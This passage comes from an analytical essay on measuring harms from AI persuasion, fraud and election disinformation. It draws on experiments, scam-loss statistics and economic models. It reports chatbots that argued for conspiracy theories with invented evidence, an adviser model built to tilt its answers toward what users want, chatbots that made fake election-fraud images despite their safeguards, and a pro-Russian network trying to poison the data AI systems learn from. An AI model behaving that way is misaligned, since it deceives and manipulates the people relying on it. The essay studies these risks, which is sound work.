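Explaining a danger does not always help either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot that took the user's side in a personal dispute. Warning people about this changed their view of the chatbot, but not its influence on them.

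### Corrections and accuracy instructions

Defenders can also change the model's instructions before a conversation or correct its claims afterwards. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it.

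In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants then had a second conversation, in which the model admitted the deception and rebutted its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. Every participant received the correction immediately, which would rarely happen outside an experiment. If the correction reached only a tenth of the people affected, the average rise would still be 13.6 − 0.1 × 19.2 = 11.7 points.

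The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points. Instructing it to use only accurate arguments cut this to 4.6, partly because the model declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. When it did argue, it was still 64% as persuasive as usual, mostly because it selected true facts that gave a misleading impression, which a fact-checker who removed every false statement would miss.

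The fourth experiment compared newer models that had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 promoted it in only 21%, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that resist such requests, but a propagandist wouldn't add an accuracy instruction and can switch to a model that complies. Averaging the four models would understate the danger from someone who can choose among them.

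### Why timing matters

Defenders can eventually defeat an attack and still suffer most of the harm it could have done. Suppose a new fraud costs victims $1 million in its first month and doubles every month until defenders stop it completely. The total is $63 million if they take six months and $4.1 billion if they take twelve. Real frauds slow down as they run out of victims, so the second figure is exaggerated, but doubling the delay can still far more than double the harm.

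Speed matters within a single attack too. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models intruders who must get through several defences before anyone detects them, and finds that the risk of a breach is very sensitive to the relative speed of the two sides. In a simple version, breaking through a defence and detecting the intruder take equally long on average, with random variation. The intruder then has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each defence and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten. If AI doubles the intruder's speed, these chances rise to 2 in 3 and about 1 in 58. Defenders would then need about 17 defences to bring the risk back to 1 in 1,000. They could also slow the attack, for example by delaying transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

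The response to cryptocurrency machines, which turn cash into cryptocurrency within minutes, shows how long defenders can take to act. Australia had about 20 of these machines in 2019 and over 2,000 by 2026. Australia's financial-intelligence agency investigated the heaviest users with police and estimated that 85% were scam victims acting under pressure or people moving money for criminals. The agency limited cash deposits and withdrawals to A$5,000, but only after the machines had spread across the country.

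Some defenders also respond much later than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defensive technology helps only if organisations invest in it. A large bank might install a new tool within weeks while a small hospital takes years, so the average delay can hide where most of the harm will occur.

### When both sides invest more

AI can help defenders as well as attackers, for example by finding flaws in software. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growing investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about but the software's developers and users do not. With simplified symbols, and as long as neither side has found every flaw, the expected number is:

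zero-days = A × (1 − D/V)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and defenders repair every flaw they find. If attackers and defenders each find 10, attackers can expect 10 × 0.9 = 9 zero-days, meaning flaws that the defenders have not found. If each side finds 50, the expected number rises to 25. At 90 each it falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. The number rises at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, and it falls later because the defenders have found nearly all of them.

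The model assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort. Defenders do better than the formula predicts if similar AI tools lead both sides to the same flaws, and worse if programmers create flaws faster than anyone repairs them.

Both sides also have to invest at the same pace. If attackers get a new tool first and find 50 flaws while defenders have found only 10, attackers can expect 50 × 0.9 = 45 zero-days, nearly twice as many as when both sides had found 50. Attackers can use these to do harm during the lag, even if defenders later find all 100 flaws.

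More generally, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern under four conditions. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there, and defenders must eventually be able to protect every point. Before then, attackers must be able to find gaps, and success at a single point must be enough to do damage. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with an unbroken wall of interceptors. Larger arsenals would then keep favouring the attacker. The models cover only one round of conflict, and the researchers had not examined in depth whether further rounds would change the result.

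They left phishing for future work. Bank transfers may meet the conditions, since a bank could in principle check every payment. Persuasion fits them less well, because nobody can list every misleading argument in advance, and even the people Orchinik and Rand warned still changed their views somewhat. Defenders against AI propaganda may therefore not win in the end.

### Attackers who change their methods

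Including defenders in a test can make the result too optimistic if the attackers in the test never change their methods. Suppose a spam filter blocks 99% of new scam messages. If each message independently has a 1% chance of getting through, a criminal who writes 100 different versions and sends each to a test account has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter. The criminal can then send that version to a million people, and it will keep getting through until somebody updates the filter. A test that tried each version once would measure a 99% block rate.

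Scammers in Australia may similarly have moved from texts to websites and social media after phone companies began blocking scam texts. Reports of text-message scams to Scamwatch, the National Anti-Scam Centre's reporting service, fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025. Over the same period, reports of online scams that cost people money rose by 31.8%, according to the centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. However, different gangs could have caused the two changes.

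### Scam losses in Australia and Singapore

Australia's figures suggest that a national response can reduce losses, but they don't show by how much. Australians reported these combined losses to banks, police and other bodies:

| Year | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| 2021 | A$1.8 billion |
| 2022 | A$3.1 billion |
| 2023 | A$2.7 billion |
| 2024 | A$2.0 billion |
| 2025 | A$2.2 billion |

The Australian government opened the National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023, and 2023 was also the first full year in which phone companies had to block scam texts. Australian losses in 2025 were 30% below their 2022 peak, while losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled over the same three years. This suggests that Australia did something right.

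The fall in losses may have other explanations. Losses in 2022 were unusually high, so some fall was likely anyway, and investment scams may have become less profitable as enthusiasm for cryptocurrency cooled. Australia's main scam-prevention law can't explain the fall, because Parliament passed it only in February 2025. More than a year later, *Wrong direction*, a report by the consumer group Financial Rights, described the law as still "gathering dust". Losses also rose by 7.8% in 2025, even though the centre was removing more websites.

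The trend became harder to read in 2025, when the exchange that collects reports from banks stopped disclosing which banks contribute. Nobody outside the exchange can tell how far a change in membership affected the total. A separate government survey found that 596,600 Australians experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. This is evidence that the number of victims really fell, though it doesn't measure their losses. Losses reported to Scamwatch in the first quarter of 2026 were 17% lower than in the same quarter of 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*.

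A change of method can greatly alter an estimate of scam losses. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) reports that a national estimate fell from NZ$3 billion to NZ$503.5 million in one year. The share of adults who had encountered a scam was almost the same, at 82% and then 83%, but the organisations behind the survey had changed how they counted losses.

In Singapore, reported scams fell 27.6%, from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025. Losses fell about 19%, from S$1.124 billion to S$913.1 million, according to totals in The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). The average loss per case therefore rose from about S$21,800 to S$24,500, so a forecast based only on the number of cases would have overstated the fall in losses. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter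 in 2025* (2026) credits measures such as requiring online platforms to disrupt malicious activity, but a comparison of two years can't separate their effect from that of other changes.

Police also recovered S$140.5 million in 2025. If all of it came from that year's cases, victims' net losses were about S$773 million, which is the better figure for estimating L.

Governments could learn more by introducing defences in stages. Australian banks have been adding a check that warns customers when the name on an account doesn't match the person they mean to pay. By the end of 2025, 82% of the country's customer-owned banks had it. Comparing how losses changed at banks that added the check early and banks that added it late would give a much better estimate of what it prevents than the national total can.

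## Allowing for competition, displacement and loss of trust

Attackers compete with one another as well as with defenders, since two gangs can't steal the same dollar and two candidates can't win the same vote. A scam can also harm people who never fall for it, for instance by leading them to ignore genuine messages. Experiments on separate individuals miss these effects, so multiplying the result per person by the population can give the wrong total even if the estimates of reach and success rate are correct.

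### When people affect one another

The multiplication assumes that each person's outcome depends on whether that person received the treatment, not on who else did. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. It is reasonable for a headache tablet, since one patient's tablet doesn't affect another's headache, but it fails when people compete for something.

*General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) simulated a $500 increase in college tuition subsidies in a model of the American economy. With wages held fixed, enrolment rose by 5.3%. When wages could adjust, it rose by only 0.46%, because a larger supply of graduates lowers their wages relative to other workers' and makes college less worthwhile.

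The subsidy also affected people whose choices it did not change. In a simulation with an extreme subsidy of $5,000, workers who never went to college earned about $9,500 more over their lifetimes, because they had become scarcer. People who would have gone to college without the subsidy earned about $7,700 less. Both figures leave out the tax rise that paid for the subsidy.

The adjustment can take time. When the simulated students failed to foresee the change in wages, the short-run rise in enrolment was much closer to 5.3%. Similarly, a new kind of fraud might at first do about as much damage as you would expect from a demonstration, then much less once rival gangs start competing.

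These results come from a model, but *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured interference in a real experiment on a French programme that gave unemployed graduates intensive help finding work. The researchers first randomly chose what share of eligible job-seekers in each of 235 areas would be offered help (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), then randomly chose which individuals would get the offer.

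After eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But those not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas where nobody got help. Compared with those untouched areas, the offer raised employment by only about 0.4 points. An ordinary trial, without untouched areas for comparison, would have put the benefit at 2.5 points. Most of that apparent gain seems to have come from jobs that other job-seekers would otherwise have got. J-PAL, a research network that studies anti-poverty programmes, reports that in the most competitive job markets the people not offered help were 7.7 points worse off.

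The evidence for displacement across all areas is only suggestive. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and it did not grow with the share of people who got help, although it would be expected to if they were taking other people's jobs. Crépon and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have been too small to detect this pattern.

### Phishing as a commons

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) applies similar reasoning to phishing, comparing it to fishing in a sea that anyone can enter. Each new boat leaves fewer fish for the others, and boats keep arriving until the average catch just covers the cost of the trip. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, and in phishing it lowers the thieves' own earnings.

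Their model starts with a pool of money that phishers could steal. The pool grows as people open accounts and add savings, and it shrinks when phishers steal from it. Each stolen dollar can remove more than a dollar from the pool, because victims guard their remaining money more carefully. New phishers enter as long as they can earn more than in their next-best job, so they stop when:

total loot / total effort = cost per unit of effort

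If AI cuts the cost of an hour's work from $10 to $1, the average loot per hour must also fall to a tenth once enough attackers have entered. The effect on total loot depends on how it changes as attackers put in more hours. Suppose attackers originally put in 10 million hours a year and stole $100 million.

With a fixed pool, attackers can steal only $100 million, so cheaper attacks draw in more attackers without increasing the total stolen. If an hour of attacking costs $1, attackers enter until they are working 100 million hours, and they divide the same $100 million.

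Now suppose that loot grows with the square root of effort, so that four times the work brings in twice as much. If k is a constant, the loot is k√E and the average loot per hour is k/√E. Setting this equal to the cost, c, gives:

E = k²/c²

loot = k²/c

A tenfold fall in cost then raises effort a hundredfold and losses tenfold, to $1 billion.

Herley and Florêncio think heavy phishing depletes the pool of money that phishers can steal, so phishing resembles neither case. In an invented example, attackers who spend E million hours a year steal 20E − E² million dollars, an average of 20 − E dollars an hour. They add hours until that average falls to what an hour costs them. If an hour costs $10, they put in 10 million hours and steal $100 million. If the cost drops to $1, they put in 19 million hours and steal $19 million.

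| How loot responds to effort | Hours at $10 | Loot at $10 | Hours at $1 | Loot at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | 10 million | $100 million | 100 million | $100 million |
| Square root of effort | 10 million | $100 million | 1 billion | $1 billion |
| Pool shrinks with effort | 10 million | $100 million | 19 million | $19 million |

Counting the extra hours but still assuming that each brings in $10 would overestimate the loot tenfold in every row. Assuming that the hours stay at their old level would give the right total for the fixed pool, but one ten times too low for the square root and about five times too high for the shrinking pool.

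Small changes in the curve can greatly change the effect of a fall in cost. If loot is proportional to effort raised to the power b, a tenfold fall in cost multiplies loot by 10^(b/(1 − b)). That is 1.8 times when b is 0.2, 10 times when b is 0.5 and 10,000 times when b is 0.8. The last figure is unrealistic, because thieves would run out of recruits or victims long before reaching it, but it shows how little we can infer from a fall in cost alone.

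### Does the theory fit fraud?

The commons model is a reason to distrust counts of attacks, because phishers may send more messages when each one earns less, just as trawlers stay at sea longer when fish become scarce. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* quotes Herley explaining that automation lowers the barrier to entry and therefore the return.

Herley and Florêncio estimated American phishing losses at $61 million a year. They reckoned that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a phishing site each year, that criminals got into half of those accounts, and that each victim lost $200. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market, so the average participant's share would have been about $540 a year.

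This supports their view that phishing paid badly, but the $200 was the median loss in a survey. The mean was $886, which would raise the total to about $270 million. A few exaggerated answers may have inflated the mean, but using the median understates the total if some victims really lose a lot.

One objection is that it may take years for criminals to stop entering the market. Herley and Florêncio reply that lucrative opportunities attract people quickly. Over 100,000 people set out for the Klondike in the six months after news of gold reached Seattle in 1897, and the gold was largely gone by the summer of 1899. Some phishers may even carry on at a loss because they are gambling on a big success or believe exaggerated stories of easy money.

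Cheaper attacks reduce the loot only if criminals already exploit the pool heavily. In the invented example, a fall in cost from $19 to $10 an hour would raise the loot from $19 million to $100 million, because few people attack at $19. Bulk phishing was already cheap in 2008, and a survey found that two-thirds of the population had received a phishing email. Romance scams, by contrast, need weeks of skilled conversation, so cheaper labour may still increase theft. AI could also enlarge the pool by reaching people in languages that the gangs don't speak.

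Losses also depend on whether new attackers can enter freely. If one gang controlled all the attacks in the example and paid $1 an hour, it would make the most profit by stopping at 9.5 million hours. It would steal nearly $100 million, about five times as much as competing attackers would. Restricting a powerful model to a few criminal groups could therefore increase losses, but only if competition would otherwise have depleted the pool.

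To find out which case is closest to the truth, researchers need to measure effort and loot together. If effort doubles and nothing else changes, total loot should stay the same with a fixed pool, rise by 41% under the square-root rule, and fall if attackers are depleting the pool. When a police raid suddenly removes a large gang, investigators could check whether its rivals' income rises enough to make up the difference. Banks could also check whether the same customers keep losing money to different gangs, which would suggest a limited supply of victims.

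Published loss figures can't settle the question because they don't measure how much effort criminals put in. Losses reported to the FBI rose fivefold between 2020 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed pool for fraud as a whole. But cryptocurrency may have enlarged the pool by giving criminals an easier way to move money, and victims may have become more willing to report losses.

### Rival campaigns

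Political campaigns also compete for a limited number of votes. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers moved opinions by about 7 points and AI by about 13. Suppose two rival campaigns talk to equal numbers of similar voters, and their effects simply add up. If both use canvassers, average opinion doesn't move. If one switches to AI, it gains about 6 points among the voters it talks to. When the other switches too, the average returns to where it began, so neither campaign keeps an advantage even though each has a reason to adopt AI whatever its rival does.

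Competition between campaigns protects the election result better than it protects voters' beliefs. When only about 1% of people respond to a campaign's invitation, very few will talk to both sides, so most of those who talk to either campaign hear only one side's case. Equal numbers move in each direction. If both campaigns use false claims, the errors in vote share cancel out, but the number of misinformed people doubles. Fraud losses don't cancel out in this way, because no rival campaign returns money to the victims.

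Unequal access leaves one side with a net gain. A slightly better model may not matter much, since the most and least persuasive chatbots in Chen and colleagues' comparison differed by only 3.6 points. A campaign that can afford to reach ten times as many voters has a much larger advantage. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a 2026 paper on AI and online information, argues that AI will most help groups with little capacity to produce content, which could narrow such gaps. It also warns that governments that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into the technology. Rivals would find it difficult to counter those narratives with better adverts.

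A rival can also attack the persuader instead of the argument. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who received a strong warning that a chatbot was politically biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. Their trust in AI chatbots in general fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and they became less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. So a campaign may be able to make an opponent's chatbot less persuasive with just a warning, but the warning may also put people off chatbots that would have corrected their mistakes.

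### When AI replaces human messages

The number of misleading AI messages can rise without any increase in misinformation. Suppose a partisan website publishes 1,000 articles a month, 300 of them misleading. If AI takes over the writing and the share of misleading articles stays the same, the number of misleading AI articles goes from zero to 300, but readers are no worse informed. They could be better informed if the software makes fewer errors than the staff did. The counterfactual harm depends on the difference in accuracy and on any increase in the number of articles people read.

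That increase is limited because people have limited time. Suppose someone reads ten posts a day, two of them misleading, and two misleading AI posts enter the feed. If these replace two accurate posts, the reader sees four misleading posts. If they replace the two misleading ones, the total stays at two. If they replace two of the original posts at random, the average is 3.6. Researchers can measure the net change by recording everything people see before and after the AI posts arrive, instead of counting only the new posts.

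The donation test has a similar limitation, because participants could give to only one charity. Hackenburg and colleagues note that donors ordinarily choose among many competing causes. If people have a fixed budget for giving, a successful appeal takes money from other charities, and total donations stay the same when every charity adopts AI.

### Models of cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what happens when political leaders can change public opinion cheaply. In the model, a leader needs a majority to enact a policy, but the policy the leader prefers can change from one period to the next. Moving opinion costs money, and moving it twice as far costs more than twice as much. Opinion stays where it is until a leader moves it again.

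A single leader in this model never moves the public towards consensus, and often moves it towards an even split. When opinion is near 50%, the leader can win a majority for either policy by persuading a few people, which is useful if the leader's plans change. Cheaper persuasion lets the leader reach that split sooner.

Two opposed leaders who take turns in power have a reason to do the opposite. If today's leader leaves the public evenly divided, the next one can easily reverse the policy, so today's leader may prefer a majority large enough to deter the rival. Suppose winning a policy is worth 1 unit and moving opinion by a share x costs kx². The rival will pay for a shift of at most √(1/k). With k = 25, that limit is 0.2, so 70% support protects a policy. With k = 6.25, the leader needs 90%. Once k falls below 4, even unanimous support is not safe, and the leader loses the incentive to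 build a large majority. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, rivalry can also produce more agreement when persuasion is expensive, but very cheap persuasion pushes opinion back towards an even split.

The model shows an incentive that no test of a single message could detect, but it is weak evidence for a forecast because it assumes that leaders can reach the whole public and that their effects on opinion last. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of GPT-4o's effect on opinions had faded after one month. Persuasion that wears off before the next decision gives a leader little insurance. In the model, polarisation means only an even split on one question, which can exist without hostility between the two sides.

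Chatbots might polarise people without anyone running a campaign. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an adviser designed both to be accurate and to please the user, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, and their beliefs become more polarised. Users who understand it can correct for the political slant, but they still learn less because the advice responds less to the facts. The model does not estimate the size of these effects. Testing for them would require asking a chatbot ordinary questions on behalf of users with different politics, rather than instructing it to persuade.

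### Dismissing true evidence as fake

Convincing fakes can help dishonest people even when nobody believes the fakes. A politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician making an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

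When the report was in writing, these responses raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively, compared with staying silent. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed the politician who stayed silent, and 32% to 34% opposed the politician who claimed the report was fake. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable. When the report was a video, the claims detectably raised support in only one of four comparisons.

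These figures overstate what AI has added, because politicians could always deny stories. Calling the story misinformation worked 0.10 standard deviations better than apologising, but only 0.06 better than a plain denial, and chance could explain the second difference. Most of the benefit may therefore come from lying, which already helped politicians before AI. But plain denials may also work better now that people worry about fakes, and the experiments couldn't test that.

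The researchers collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before realistic AI video was widely available, so their reassuring result for video may be out of date. Participants also saw no reply from journalists, and in a further experiment fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain. Repetition might also reduce the gain, since voters learn nothing from a claim of fakery if every guilty politician makes one.

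*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability, in a viewer's mind, that a genuine recording is fake. In a simple version, if viewers think that 10 of every 100 recordings are fake, the dividend is 10%. Digital signatures can prove where a recording came from, which removes the dividend for signed recordings but raises it for the rest. Suppose that 80 of the 90 genuine recordings are signed. That leaves 10 genuine and 10 fake recordings unsigned, so the dividend for a genuine unsigned recording rises to 50%. A witness whose phone is too old to sign recordings could then find it harder to be believed.

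Real audiences don't always reason this way. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a fake recording that circulated in Sudan. Only 10.3% of the comments raised the possibility of AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source. Commenters mostly judged the recording by whether it suited their politics. The study covers one recording and a self-selected group of commenters, but it suggests that partisans may dismiss inconvenient evidence with or without deepfakes.

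### Distrust and the cost of checking

Falsely claiming that evidence is fake can do harm even if nobody believes the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who faces a recording of an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the voice. Even if the judges in an international trial reject this claim, it can help the defence, for example because the prosecution must spend time proving that the recording is real.

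Ordinary people also spend time checking messages. Suppose 100 million adults each spent a hypothetical extra minute a week on it, or about 87 million hours a year in total. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth $1.7 billion, nearly twice the $893 million in losses that victims linked to AI in their complaints to the FBI in 2025. The harm equation would leave out this time because it counts only successful attacks.

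Distrust also makes people harder to defraud, so whether it does more harm than good depends on how many genuine messages they reject. Suppose someone receives five scams and 500 genuine messages a month, and growing suspicion makes them ignore half the scams and 2% of the genuine messages. Each month they would avoid 2.5 scams on average and miss 10 genuine messages. Some of those may be harmless to miss, like newsletters, but one could be about a hospital appointment. Herley and Florêncio thought the loss of trust in email and online shopping mattered more than the money phishers stole, though they didn't estimate the size of that loss.

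Fear of fakes can also lead people to more reliable sources. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 17,199 readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. Some took a quiz on telling real photographs from AI-generated ones and got 28% of the answers right. A comparison group took a quiz about where photographs came from.

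The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and slightly lowered trust in every news source, including the newspaper itself. Yet readers who took it visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions (roughly 3% instead of 4%). Campante and colleagues explain this by supposing that AI makes every source less reliable but reduces the reliability of careful newspapers less than that of the alternatives, so people can value a newspaper more even though they trust it less.

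A survey that measured only trust would have missed that benefit. But 94% of the participants already subscribed, and the extra visits came from heavy readers. Light readers, who visited the website about once every three days, did not visit more often after learning how easily AI could fool them.

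## Comparing disinformation forecasts with what was observed

Forecasts about AI and elections can be checked after the election. Experts warned of AI propaganda before the American elections of 2020, 2024 and 2026, and there is now enough evidence to compare some of these warnings with what happened. The comparison works best one term of the harm equation at a time, because a forecaster can be right that propagandists will produce far more material but wrong that it will change many minds.

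### Early demonstrations and warnings

One of the best-known early demonstrations, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3, a model from 2020. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Russia or Iran, and had the model write new articles making the same points. In a survey of 8,221 Americans, 24.4% of those who read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 43.5% of those who read an AI article and 47.4% of those who read an original. When a person edited the model's instructions or discarded its weaker articles, the AI versions could be as persuasive as the originals.

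A propagandist who replaced human writers with unedited GPT-3 would have persuaded fewer people in an audience of the same size. If 10 million people read an AI article, the effect of 19.1 percentage points implies 1.9 million new believers. That projection is alarming on its own, but the human-written originals would have produced 2.3 million, about 400,000 more. Any additional harm from AI had to come from more articles or more readers, and the experiment measured neither.

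Public warnings rarely included a number that anyone could check. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes the expectation that 2024 would be the "first AI election". In a Marist University poll before the 2026 midterms, 85% of Americans said AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the elections, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). A single misleading advert would make that prediction true. A testable version would specify an amount, such as a shift of at least 1 percentage point in a national vote, and what evidence would count, before the election.

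### Counting fakes in 2024

The most famous fake of 2024 was an automated phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Nobody repeated it, perhaps partly because regulators fined the consultant behind it $6 million. A test of voice cloning would have shown that the call was cheap to make, but it would not have accounted for the fine that may have deterred others.

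In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that something similar to each of the other 39, which included four financial scams, could be made with a photo editor or a voice actor for no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an educational charity, which found that misinformation about the American election used "cheap fakes", made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content.

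This is good evidence that propagandists didn't need AI to make the fakes people noticed. It is weaker evidence about campaigns that would be worthwhile only if each fake cost almost nothing. At $300 each, 39 fakes cost less than $12,000, which most campaigns could afford. Making a different fake for each of 10,000 towns would cost $3 million at that price, or $10,000 if AI cut the price to $1 each.

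The database may also have missed most of the fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, but point out that a list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had a similar number of entries, 133, over a somewhat longer period. Two lists of similar length can both be badly incomplete, and the overlap between them is more informative. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next:

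estimated total = (cases on first list × cases on second list) / cases on both

If the two lists shared 50 cases, the estimate would be 78 × 133 / 50, or about 207. If they shared only 10, it would be about 1,037. These overlaps are invented, and even the real overlap would probably give too low a total, because both lists rely on cases that attracted publicity and neither would include AI-written text that nobody recognised.

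Sorting cases by whether they deceive people also leaves out propaganda that may work without fooling anyone. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, softened his image with AI-generated cartoon avatars and won the presidency. NPR (2024) reported that Golkar, a party that supported him, released an AI-generated video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and influencers mostly made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote someone, because this reduced their legal and reputational risks. Fact-checkers had expected hidden, deceptive use. A test of whether people can spot a fake would therefore miss much of what campaigns did with AI.

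The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections of 2024, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI also did not drive two of the biggest false stories before the American vote, the claims that immigrants were eating pets and the falsehoods about hurricane relief. However, Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that researchers had too little data to conclude whether AI mattered. Brookings' position is the more defensible one on small effects, but a wave of fakes large enough to dominate the campaign would have been hard to miss.

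### Elections in 2025 and the 2026 midterms

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion during real campaigns. They randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. In the United States, the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects on opposing voters in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Simon notes that the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video adverts do. Like other paid experiments, this one did not measure how many people such an AI would reach outside the study.

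Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake video imitating a national news bulletin falsely showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. The video did not change the winner, but it could have reduced her share by a point or two, and no one would be able to tell.

Forecasts of a flood of AI content came true in the 2026 midterms, which had far more of it than any earlier American election. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-generated or AI-enhanced adverts by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the number at 164 in early September, with just under $80 million in spending. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the project had found 220 adverts and over $137 million in spending by October, compared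 with $50,000 in the whole 2024 election cycle. Researchers found these adverts partly through news reports and disclaimers, so the totals are probably too low, and the increase may partly reflect closer scrutiny.

The predicted effects of AI-generated political adverts are much harder to find than the adverts themselves. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Talarico's win shows that the deepfakes did not cost him the seat, but not whether he would have won by more without them. The spending totals have a similar weakness, because most of the money in a television campaign pays for airtime, and a campaign without AI would probably have filled the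 same slots with ordinary adverts. AI's contribution would then be the difference in effect between the two kinds of advert, which may be close to zero.

Voters' use of chatbots also fell short of some expectations. In a survey by a foundation for political consultants, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 8% of adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the surveys covered different populations and some people may have turned to a chatbot after Pew asked them. But about 40% of voters, twice the share who planned to use AI, had already received election information through an AI summary in their search results, so a forecast of reach based only on chatbot use would have missed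 this larger audience.

A Princeton project found that chatbots and search summaries correctly answered about 92% to 95% of questions about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote, though they were less accurate in Spanish. If each of the 8% of adults who used a chatbot asked one such question, 4 to 6 adults in every 1,000 would have received a wrong answer. Errors that common could change the result of a close local election, but only if people acted on them and the errors affected one side more than the other.

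Safety tests had been more alarming. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, got several chatbots to produce fake photographs of election fraud, such as a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes The Atlantic, which called such results "ominous". *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most couldn't identify AI-generated media, even when they had made it themselves. These tests showed that the safeguards failed, but forecasting the effect on voters would also have required estimates of how many people would make such pictures, see them and believe them. According to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), some experts worried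 more that voters would dismiss genuine material, a problem known as the liar's dividend.

### Two audits of the same Russian network

Propagandists can also try to reach voters through the chatbots themselves. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers. Some researchers suspect that its real purpose is to get its claims into the data that AI systems learn from or search, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

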